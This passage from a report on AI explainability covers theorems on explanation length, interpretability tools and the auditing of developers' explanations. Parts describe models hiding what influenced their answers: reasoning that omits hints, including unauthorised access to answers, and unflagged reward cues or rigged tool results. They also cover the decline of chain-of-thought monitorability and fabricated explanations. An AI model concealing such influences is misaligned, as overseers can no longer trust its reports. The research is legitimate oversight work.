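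Rare inputs can also become common, and an attacker can make this happen on purpose. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that any explanation that simplifies a model will do much worse than the model on some mix of inputs, even if the two perform almost equally well on the training data. Such a mix contains more of the inputs the explanation gets wrong. If the explanation is wrong on one input in 1,000 and those inputs grow to a tenth of the total, its error rises from 0.1 to 10 per cent, although the model has not changed.

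### Rao's trilemma

Rao uses these results to derive what he calls a regulatory impossibility theorem. He argues that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations. Regulators must therefore restrict models to a complexity that people can follow, accept some error in the explanations, or accept that people will not understand the models and look for another kind of assurance.

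This is a useful description of the choices, but it is too strong as a theorem because the proof relies on the general bound above, which does not grow as the model becomes more complex. Rao has shown that the error cannot be zero but has not ruled out a negligible error. An explanation that was wrong on one input in a billion would satisfy most regulators.

A more modest result in the same paper is better supported. For any model and any tolerated error, an explanation must have some minimum length, and nobody can comply with a rule that demands a shorter one at that level of error. Nobody can compute this minimum for a real frontier model. Rao recommends that rules state both a maximum length and a maximum error, and this report returns to that recommendation when it discusses what a regulator should ask for.

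He also suggests that the AI Act may already contradict itself, because Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output while other provisions require accuracy. But Article 13 requires "sufficient" transparency, which would conflict with those provisions only if "sufficient" meant complete.

### Surprise, explanation and complexity

Rao's models always give the same output for the same input, whereas language models generate words partly at random. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) covers both kinds. It also considers how well the model performs, which matters because a bad model can be very easy to explain.

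Their result is an inequality about one input x and one output y:

surprise + explanation length + 2 log₂(explanation length + 1) ≥ complexity + c

**Surprise** is −log₂ Q(y given x), where Q(y given x) is the probability the model gives to output y given input x. If the model gives the correct output a probability of one in eight, its surprise is three bits. A good model has low surprise at correct outputs. Surprise is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text.

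**Explanation length** is the number of characters in the explanation multiplied by the number of bits per character, which is seven for ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. The explanation must be completely faithful, which Suzuki and Wang define to mean that a program fixed in advance can read it and calculate, to any desired precision, the probability that the model gives to every possible output for this input.

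The **complexity** of an answer y given a question x is the length of the shortest program that produces y when it receives x. If the question contains the answer, the complexity is low, however long the answer is.

The constant **c** does not depend on the model, the input or the output. It is negative, so it weakens the bound.

The proof constructs a program that prints y. Given a completely faithful explanation of what the model does with x, a computer can work out the probability of every possible output. It places the outputs in a fixed order along a line from 0 to 1 and gives each a stretch as long as its probability. A binary fraction inside an output's stretch then identifies that output. More likely outputs have longer stretches, so they generally need fewer digits. This method, Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, uses at most four digits more than the output's surprisal, log₂(1/p), where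 p is the probability the model gives it.

Combining the explanation, the name of y, and a program that decodes such names gives a program that prints y when given x. Its length is roughly the length of the explanation plus the surprise, with a constant for the decoder and a logarithmic term for marking where the explanation ends. This total cannot be less than the complexity of y given x, which is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x.

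So if the correct output is complex and the model's surprise is low, the explanation has to supply the rest of the information. Suppose the output has a complexity of 1,000 bits and the model's surprise is 200 bits. (Even a good model can give the correct output a probability of one in 2^200, because any particular long answer is very improbable.) Ignoring the constant, the explanation length and its logarithmic term must add up to at least 800 bits. The shortest length that satisfies this is 781 bits, or 112 ASCII characters, since the logarithmic term is then a little over 19 bits.

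| Surprise of the model (bits) | Minimum explanation (bits) | ASCII characters |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 781 | 112 |
| 600 | 383 | 55 |
| 950 | 40 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The table holds the complexity at 1,000 bits and shows how quickly the required explanation shrinks as the model gets worse. A completely faithful explanation of a model that guesses blindly is very short, because it only has to state that fact.

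Suzuki and Wang conclude that four things cannot all be true: the task is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is completely faithful, and people can understand it. Their only assumption about what people can understand is that an explanation has to be short enough to read. They argue that a long text repetitive enough to skim would not be an exception, because it would have a short equivalent, and the inequality rules out all short texts.

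### From one answer to a whole model

The inequality sets a low minimum length for an explanation of one answer, such as 112 characters. This minimum can never be much more than the length of the answer itself, because a program can always contain the answer and print it. For a 500-word reply, the minimum is at most about 500 words, which is short enough for anyone to read.

The theorem places no requirement on an explanation of a loan decision, because the output is "accept" or "refuse", which has a complexity of a few bits at most. "The model refuses this application with a probability of exactly 70 per cent" would count as a completely faithful explanation under Suzuki and Wang's definition, since it gives the probability of both outputs. But it would be useless to the applicant, who wants to know why. The rights described in the last section are mostly about decisions of this kind, and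 the theorem does not affect them.

Complete explanations become a real problem when they have to cover the whole model. Suzuki and Wang show only that a global explanation must be at least about as long as the longest local explanation, because it also explains each individual answer. If one answer takes two pages to explain, an explanation of the whole model needs at least about two pages.

The method gives a stronger result when it treats a long list of questions as a single input and the list of answers as a single output. The global explanation must then supply the difference between the complexity of all the answers together and the model's total surprise. For example, suppose a model has memorised a million people's telephone numbers, each with ten random digits. Each number has a complexity of about 33 bits, so a local explanation can be a few characters long. Together, the numbers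 have a complexity of about 33 million bits. If the model recites them without error, a completely faithful explanation of it needs about 4.7 million characters, because it has to contain all the numbers.

A frontier model has absorbed a great many facts that follow from no general rule, which is a good reason to believe that nobody will write a short and complete explanation of it. This should not matter much to a regulator, because she doesn't need a list of those facts. She needs to know, for example, that the model has memorised private telephone numbers and gives them to anyone who asks, which takes one line to say, but she doesn't need the numbers themselves. Grünwald and Vitányi describe a formal version of this distinction, which divides the description of an object into a structural part, which carries its meaning, and a random part. The theorems about explanation don't separate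 the two parts and count every bit equally.

### How much the inequality proves about real models

The constant c can matter a great deal, because in Suzuki and Wang's proof it lowers the bound by at least three times the length of the program that reads the explanation. This reduction is small for a simple program. But people bring a lot of knowledge to what they read. For example, "It names the capital of whatever country the user mentions" explains nearly two hundred answers in one line, because the reader knows the capitals or can look them up. A program that could read the sentence as a person does would be enormous, and the constant would then be so large that the inequality might not constrain any explanation people would actually write. The worked example leaves out the constant, so it shows how the terms trade off but should not be taken as a measurement.

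The bound is useful only if the complexity of correct outputs is well above the model's surprise at them, and the authors anticipate that the two might be nearly equal. Even a perfect model has some surprise when several answers are acceptable. Its average surprise is the entropy of the task, a measure of how unpredictable the outputs are. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives a theorem that average complexity exceeds entropy by at most the complexity of the rule that generates the probabilities, plus a constant. If a short rule generated all the right answers, with some random variation, the gap would be small and a short explanation might exist.

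Suzuki and Wang reply with their Proposition 7, which proves that the gap can be arbitrarily large. Their example is a task whose only possible output is a long random string. A perfect model predicts this output with certainty, so the entropy is zero, but the complexity is the full length of the string. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) makes the same point with a source that has only two possible messages. Its entropy is at most one bit, but each message can be arbitrarily complex.

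The example answers the objection that the gap must always be small, but it doesn't show that the gap is large for ordinary language. Suzuki and Wang treat a large gap for ordinary language as a hypothesis and note that no calculation can confirm it. Their evidence is that programs wrote text poorly until models became very large. The hypothesis is plausible, since much of what people ask depends on names, dates and other facts that no short rule would generate.

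However, a complex world forces an explanation to be long only when the model has to capture that complexity to perform well. An example in the appendix starts with a simple set of probabilities and very slightly changes the probability of one extremely complex output. The true probabilities are now extremely complex too, because anyone who knew them exactly could find that output. Yet a model that ignores the change performs almost perfectly and has a short, complete explanation.

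The counting arguments also do not establish how complex a trained model is. They show that almost every possible function is too complex for a short explanation, but training does not pick functions at random. It favours functions that exploit regularities in the data, and these belong to the small minority with shorter descriptions. The number of weights sets only an upper limit on a model's complexity. Researchers have to determine by experiment how much of a real model they can explain, and the next section covers this work.

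The shortest description may also be of no help to a reader. A program that learns a board game purely by playing against itself may end up with many millions of weights, but if the training is exactly repeatable, the rules of the game, the training code and the starting values for its random choices are enough to produce every one of them. That recipe might be a few dozen pages long. It completely describes the trained program, but someone who read it all would still not know why the program made a particular move. The inequality does not distinguish such a recipe from a good explanation, because it places no limit on how long a computer may take to work out the probabilities. Suzuki and Wang list this as a limitation. For a language model, the recipe would also have to include the training data, which may well be longer than the weights.

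### What this means for a rule

Suzuki and Wang want regulators to assume that "the faithfulness of AI explanations is always incomplete". For explanations of a whole frontier model, this is good advice. A law that required such an explanation to be both complete and readable would probably be impossible to obey, and would tempt developers to supply something readable and call it complete. Suzuki and Wang recognise an exception when a simpler model will do, as it might for the lender in the last section.

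The advice is easy to misuse, though. The theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, and the paper leaves slightly wrong ones to future work. The theorem therefore doesn't justify a developer giving a false explanation or refusing to give a partial one. A developer also could not easily use it to prove that its own model cannot be explained, because that would require a lower limit on a complexity that nobody can compute.

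An incomplete explanation can also be entirely true. Rao defines an explanation as a substitute for the model, with an output for every input, so anything it leaves out counts as an error. Most useful statements about a model are not substitutes for it. "Changing only the applicant's address never changes the decision" is one sentence long, covers every possible application, and may be exactly right, but nobody could use it to predict a decision. Neither paper sets a minimum length for such statements. Regulators often care about them most, and the hard part is finding out whether they are true.

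A model's weights and the code that runs them already describe it completely, but a person can't usefully read them. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a model with seven billion weights, which is very small by current standards, takes up 56 billion bits at eight bits per weight. A person reading day and night gets through about four billion bits a year, so reading this model would take about 14 years.

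Although nobody can read the whole model, a computer can run it, so an auditor with access can test a developer's one-page explanation without a copy of the weights. She can choose the inputs on which the explanation seems most likely to fail and see what the model does with them. If the page is a simplified substitute for the whole model, Rao's theorem guarantees that it is wrong on some inputs, but these may be so rare that she never finds one.

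## How much of a real model can researchers explain today?

Researchers can explain parts of what a frontier model does, but nobody can fully explain one. The most exact experiments use models so small that a computer can try every input, and they show how quickly the computation needed for certainty grows. For large models, researchers have several tools for describing some of what happens inside, and they can also read what the model writes about its own reasoning.

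### Proofs about very small models

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of the about 16.8 million possible inputs.

The researchers also worked out how the models find the largest of the four numbers. Each model divides its attention among the numbers, giving each about 3.4 times as much as it would give a number smaller by one, so the largest usually gets most of the attention. The model then copies what it attends to into its answer. This explanation is short and appears to be right, but it is harder to prove, which here means guaranteeing a level of accuracy without running the model on every input.

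Each proof combines a calculation with a general argument. The calculation takes a model's weights and produces a number, and the argument shows that the model's accuracy can't be lower than that number. Since the argument is short, Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the arithmetic operations in the calculation. They tried 102 proof strategies on the models, including these three:

| Proof | What it uses | Operations (approx.) | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions (approx.) |
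|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the model's internals | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Cubic | The model's division into separate parts | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | The whole explanation above | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The cubic proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. Because of the way attention mixes numbers, a model that gets these right must also get the more varied inputs right. The sub-cubic proof saves more work by treating many cases as one. If the other numbers are well below the largest, it assumes that they all interfere with the model's answer as much as the worst of them could. When the model might fail in that worst case, the proof counts the whole group as wrong, even if the model gets nearly all of it right. The guaranteed accuracy therefore falls to 70 per cent, although the models' actual accuracy is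 unchanged.

The last column shows each proof's "unexplained dimensionality", which is the number of values someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour fully if the proof is right about the model's structure. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs a score for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion values. Knowing how the model's parts fit together reduces this to thousands.

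These measures are valuable because they don't depend on how convincing an explanation sounds. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be higher for models that fitted the explanation more closely. But an auditor who saw only a guarantee of 70 per cent couldn't tell whether the model was poor or the proof was weak.

Small errors are a bigger problem. The table of numbers that controls attention in these models is almost entirely one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, so ignoring the rest does little harm. But the model produces this table by multiplying several others, and when Gross and colleagues simplified each of those separately, they had to assume that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting allowance for error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

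Suppose each layer of a ten-layer model could at worst triple an error it received, but errors mostly cancel out in practice. Anyone who can't explain why they cancel must allow for an error 59,049 times as large as the original. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation, and suggest that future work might settle for arguments about typical cases. Such arguments would give a regulator weaker assurance, particularly if attackers are looking for atypical cases.

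Later work has used compact proofs to judge between explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes how two groups of researchers explained networks trained on the same algorithmic task and reached explanations that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, wrote a fuller explanation and turned it into a proof. The proof ran three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of their networks. They could get no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

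Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare several methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and find compact proofs promising. Jaburi helped with one of the original proofs, so their assessment isn't wholly independent. The networks in all this work are also tiny. A threefold saving wouldn't help with a language model, which has far too many possible inputs for brute force.

### Looking inside a large model

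For large models, researchers give up the guarantee and use tools that simplify what they find inside.

| Method | What it outputs | A common test of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of labelled "features" active at each word or part of a word | Rebuild the activations from the features and see how much worse the model performs |
| Attribution graph | A diagram of the features that contributed to one output | Strengthen or suppress a feature and see whether the output changes as expected |
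| Sparse-weight model | A small circuit that performs one task | Disable everything outside the circuit and see whether it still works |
| Activation oracle | An answer to a question about some activations | Ask about things the researcher already knows |
| Natural language autoencoder | A prose description of an activation | Turn the prose back into an activation and compare it with the original |

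A **sparse autoencoder** learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. A person or another model then labels each feature by reading the passages where it is most active.

Rewriting a model's internal activity in a more readable form loses information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a single layer of a language model usually left it predicting text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This was a rough estimate in a forum comment, and the tools have since changed, but expressing the loss as computing power is still useful because the usual percentages can make it look small. More recently, the company Goodfire argued that individual neurons are easier to interpret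 than people had assumed. According to testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, Goodfire's evidence includes an experiment in which removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, though that might still be a considerable loss in terms of computing power.

Sparse autoencoders also produce too much output to read. Even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). Researchers there tried averaging the activations over each conversational turn before extracting features. A language model acting as judge chose the averaged features as the better full description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. But it could use them to identify the right turn out of ten only 74 per cent of the time,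 against 95 per cent with the longer feature lists.

An **attribution graph** estimates how much each feature contributed to one output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes using one on a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The graph indicated that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and had relied more on its own result than on the tool's.

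Attribution graphs often fail to provide a good local explanation. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that they gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even in those cases, the graphs showed only a small part of the model's mechanisms.

OpenAI researchers have tried to build models that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained **sparse-weight models**, in which most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the matching quotation mark, they found circuits small enough for a person to follow. However, making the weights sparser made the models less capable, and the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of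 non-zero weights. Frontier models are far larger, and explaining a sparse model doesn't explain the model a company sells.

All these methods can mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using standard statistics, they found activity that appeared to predict social emotions. Méloux and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders, and even causal analyses, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Regulators could reasonably require a developer that submits an explanation to show that the same method finds nothing comparable in an untrained copy of the model.

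### Turning activations into prose

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes **activation oracles**, which are versions of the model trained further to answer questions about activations placed in their prompts. They are easy to use but sensitive to wording. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded questions slightly, scores moved by up to ten percentage points in either direction. Their oracles also gave confident but made-up answers, and a question can suggest the content of such answers.

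A **natural language autoencoder**, the tool Anthropic used on Mythos 5, describes an activation without being given a question. It consists of two models. The first writes the description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards a close match between the original and rebuilt activations, which doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first train both models on ordinary summaries of text, then penalise the first model for drifting too far from that starting point.

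The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

Anthropic's autoencoders failed to reconstruct 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in activations at the one layer they covered. They scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores zero and perfect reconstruction scores one.

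The 60 to 80 per cent figure does not measure how much of the model's behaviour is explained. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) illustrates the difference between matching a model's activations and reproducing its outputs, using a related experiment on ethical dilemmas. The researchers edited a model's activations to imitate the effect of changing its prompt. In one model, edits designed to match the outputs recovered 47.8 per cent of the effect on those outputs. Edits designed to match the activations matched them more closely but recovered only 20.4 per cent.

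Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their tool's descriptions contain false statements at "a substantial rate". For example, when given a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Anyone can check claims about the text by reading it, but nobody can check a claim about what the model believes that way.

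Causal tests provide limited evidence that a description of a model's activations is accurate. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to suggest "mouse", converted it back into an activation and added the difference to the model's own. This changed the rhyme about half the time, so the original description reflected something that influenced the output.

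*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a good objection to stronger claims, such as that the tool reveals a model's beliefs. Suppose the tool reports that a model believes someone is testing it, and this report becomes rarer when researchers make the test more realistic. The report would also become rarer if the activation recorded only that the prompt looked artificial. The experiment therefore shows that the tool has found something related to tests, but not that the model holds a belief.

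More training doesn't reliably make the descriptions more truthful. In Anthropic's models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that standard training in three families of open models made descriptions better at predicting behaviour but added more unsupported details. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), rewarding true claims in a short final stage of training considerably reduced false ones, but doing so throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges.

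### What the model writes about its own reasoning

The chain of thought is the easiest explanation to get, because the model writes it anyway and anyone can read it without special tools. To test it, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

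In an early version of this test, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". Models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) later tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. It reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. One kind of hint, which a regulator would want to know about, told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude mentioned this hint 41 per cent of the time and R1 19 per cent.

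Newer models can also fail to mention what influenced their answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a line to its instructions implying that even numbers earned a reward, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The effect was sensitive to the exact prompt. In the published example, the model's reply is just a number, so the experiment tests whether a model mentions an influence without being asked more than whether its written reasoning is faithful.

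Models' written reasoning seems to be becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Developers can train models to disclose more often when a hint influenced their answer, but the improvement may not carry over to other influences. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method that gained 35 percentage points in tests with hints but only two on more general questions. A regulator who relied on a published hint test would soon be measuring how well developers had prepared for that test.

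### Predicting behaviour

A good explanation of a model's behaviour should help a person predict what the model would have done in different circumstances. Karvonen and colleagues used this test to compare three of the tools. They collected unexpected behaviours from two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-27B, and measured how often each occurred before and after various edits to the prompt. They then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit would greatly change how often the behaviour occurred. Claude always saw the transcript, and in some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

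None of the tools made the predictor more accurate. Predictors from OpenAI and Google gave the same result, which is more credible because the researchers had helped to develop some of the tools. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

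Bazzani and Mossing tested whether a judge could tell why Qwen3-8B got a question wrong using only an autoencoder's description of the model's activations. They showed the model 30 questions with the right answer marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to find out whether it had caused the error. After an early gain, longer training and better autoencoders hardly improved the judge's results. One possible reason is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input, in which case better descriptions of them won't help much.

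These were fairly small models. The same kinds of tool have also helped investigators find secrets that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The tools seem better at suggesting what to look for than at establishing a cause.

Changing the input and running the model again is a more direct way to find a cause. Gemma, for example, kept giving the wrong range for a short piece of code that generates random numbers. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the code's two parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when Karvonen and colleagues renamed them "a" and "b". The misleading names were evidently a large part of the cause. An automated investigation of this kind costs about one or two dollars and needs only black-box access, but it doesn't reveal the mechanism inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the written explanations it produces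 are probably incomplete or partly wrong, though other people can still check the measured rates.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. Lindsey writes that the team now focuses on research likely to help safety immediately or within six to 18 months, such as finding misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in writing and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, while translating activations into text was proving more practical.

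*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier. Neither decision proves that full explanation is impossible. But these researchers have the weights, the training data and strong incentives to succeed, and they have stopped pursuing full explanation as their main goal. A regulator who required it now would be demanding something that even the people best placed to produce it no longer prioritise.

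Anthropic already bases some of the monitors that watch its models in use on text-producing tools, but its team says that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That fits the evidence on false claims and is a good reason not to accept the tools' output as an explanation without another test. The UK's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) says that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops.

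### What a developer could truthfully supply

A developer can supply a partial explanation of a named behaviour and a measurement of how much that explanation leaves out. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) contains a good example. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions that researchers gave it, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when they added a statement that the user intended harm.

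The researchers traced much of the drop in accuracy to an interaction between features that detect harm and a feature associated with refusal, which reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. When they suppressed the refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93 per cent, so the explanation accounts for about 87 per cent of the lost accuracy on these questions. They described the work as preliminary, and it may not hold for open-ended questions or newer models. However, anyone with white-box access to the model and the same features could repeat the test.

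A developer without such a mechanism could still report which changes to the input alter a behaviour, how often, and over how many runs. For the lender in the earlier example, that might be the share of refusals that turn into acceptances when only the address changes. The developer could also supply the chain of thought as a record of what the model wrote, preferably with test results showing whether it mentions known influences on the behaviour.

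In each case, the developer would have to name the model version and the inputs it tested, and report the cases the explanation failed to cover. The developer could not truthfully say that it had found every cause of the behaviour, or that the explanation would hold on inputs unlike those it had tested.

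## Can an outsider check a developer's explanation without seeing the model?

An outsider usually can't tell from an explanation alone whether it is true. If she can also query the model, she may catch a false explanation, but this can take hundreds or thousands of queries. A developer can also use cryptography to prove, without revealing the model, that it ran a stated method on a fixed model, though this doesn't prove that the resulting explanation is faithful.

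### The bouncer problem

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) shows that a company can give a false explanation for a decision made by a model that runs on its own servers. The company makes the decision with the real model, which uses a forbidden fact about the person. It then builds a substitute model that ignores this fact but gives the same answer for that person, and presents the substitute's reasoning as the explanation for the decision. A bouncer does something similar when he turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but, because that is illegal, tells them they have the wrong shoes.

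The bank in the earlier example could easily do this. It requires 50 points for a loan, and the applicant it refused had exactly 50 before it deducted ten for her address. The bank can explain the refusal with a substitute rule that ignores addresses and requires 60 points. She would have 50 points under that rule, so she would still be refused. Everything the bank tells her about her own case will pass a check, including the advice that she would have got the loan with an income of €45,000.

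This substitute gives the right answer for everyone in the district, so her neighbours could compare letters for years without finding a mistake. To expose the lie, someone would have to compare two applicants with the same finances, one from inside the district and one from outside, who both have at least 50 but fewer than 60 points before any deduction.

Le Merrer and Trédan prove that nobody can detect the trick from a single decision and its explanation, because there is always a substitute model that ignores the forbidden facts and gives the same decision. One example is a model that refuses anyone whose permitted details match hers exactly and accepts everyone else. That rule would look odd, but the company has plenty of others to choose from, since exactly half of all possible yes-or-no models that ignore the forbidden facts give her the same answer as the real model.

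A person who receives an explanation for a decision can check that it describes them accurately and fits the decision, but not that the stated reason always leads to that decision. To disprove the explanation, they need what Le Merrer and Trédan call an incoherent pair, meaning two people who get different results even though the details the model is allowed to use are the same for both. For example, a guest whom a bouncer turns away because of their shoes has found such a pair if they see the bouncer admit someone in the same shoes. A model that uses a forbidden fact always has at least one incoherent pair, so testing every possible input would reveal it. Such testing is impossible for a model with many input variables, and failing to find a pair doesn't prove that the company is honest.

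### How many checks it takes

If a fraction p of checks would expose the lie, and the checks are independent, the chance that n checks catch it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one check in 1,000 exposes a developer's lie. An auditor who runs 1,000 checks then has a 63 per cent chance of catching it, and needs about 3,000 checks to reach 95 per cent. If one check in a million exposes the lie, reaching 95 per cent takes about three million.

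Le Merrer and Trédan measured p on the public German Credit Dataset, which labels 1,000 bank customers as good or bad risks. They trained 30 small neural networks on it and treated four of the customers' details as forbidden. For each of 50 customers kept out of the training data, they swapped in the forbidden details of each of the other 49 in turn and checked whether the prediction changed.

| Details swapped | Checks that exposed the model | Pairs needed for a 99% chance (approx.) |
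|---|---|---|
| Sex and personal status | 0.27% | 1,700 |
| Age | 1.40% | 330 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 250 |
| Whether the person is a foreigner | 2.27% | 200 |
| All four together | 4.25% | 110 |

The last column comes from the formula above. Le Merrer and Trédan give higher numbers, from 160 pairs for all four details to 2,555 for sex and personal status. They say these are for 99 per cent confidence, but they match the formula at 99.9 per cent. The exposure rates are averages across networks that varied a lot, so some networks would have been much harder to catch.

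Random values for the forbidden details exposed the networks more often, in 8.09 per cent of checks. But random values produce unrealistic customers, which a company might notice. The company could also limit the number of queries or ban people who send too many.

Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that their findings cast doubt on the whole idea of explaining a remote model. That seems right for a customer who has only one letter, but it is too pessimistic for a regulator who can make the company answer queries, since a computer can send 2,555 pairs quickly. The regulator will have more trouble with a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances, or one that uses facts she doesn't know to vary in her queries.

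Frontier models' answers can vary randomly between runs, which complicates the check. If a model refuses an application in 70 per cent of runs, two runs of the identical application will give different answers 42 per cent of the time, so one incoherent pair proves nothing. The auditor has to compare refusal rates. She would need about 1,250 runs of each version of the application to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a refusal rate of 70 per cent from one of 75 per cent with the usual statistical test.

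### Choosing a convenient explanation

A company can mislead people without inventing a substitute model, by choosing which explanation of its real model to give. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, such as a dispute between a bank and an applicant it has refused. Engineers debugging a model want the most useful explanation, while the bank has many explanations to choose from and wants one that the applicant can't contest.

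The developer can choose the explanation method. Several popular methods, including LIME and SHAP, score how much each input contributed to a decision. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to the same model and the same person. One method rated the first of the twelve inputs as a strong contributor, while another gave most weight to the ninth. Counterfactual explanations leave as much choice. For a common type of model trained on the German Credit data, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

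SHAP has to compare the applicant with a reference group, and the bank can choose that group too. In a simple example from Bordt and colleagues, changing the group moved almost all of the credit for a decision from one input to another. If the bank compares the applicant only with her neighbours, her address will appear to make no difference, because they all live in the same district.

Even the choice of model can change an explanation. Two models trained on diabetes data agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but their explanations could differ for a patient about whom they agreed. In another test, the SHAP explanations of a classifier that was 96 per cent accurate were hard to tell apart from those of a classifier trained on random labels.

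Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, so an examiner can't say which of two reasonable explanations is correct. If the examiner can query the model, Bordt and colleagues advise ignoring the company's explanations and testing the decisions directly.

That is mostly right for scores that divide responsibility for a decision among its inputs, but not for a specific question, such as whether the bank would have accepted her if she had lived at another address. A regulator can remove much of the company's freedom by deciding in advance which such questions the company must answer. The answers then give the auditor definite claims to test.

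### Explanations that cover only a few people

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that customers who can't query a model often can't check its explanations, even by pooling the decisions and explanations they have received. The paper treats a local explanation as a simple rule together with the region of inputs it covers, such as "we refuse people who earn less than €42,000 and owe more than €9,000". To check whether the rule is accurate, the customers need the decisions given to other people in that region.

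In the worst case, the number of cases customers need to collect is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people covered by the narrowest explanation. If an explanation covers one applicant in 10,000, a group has to collect about 100,000 cases to expect ten that the explanation covers. A local explanation can be short because it covers so few cases, but that also makes it hard for customers to check.

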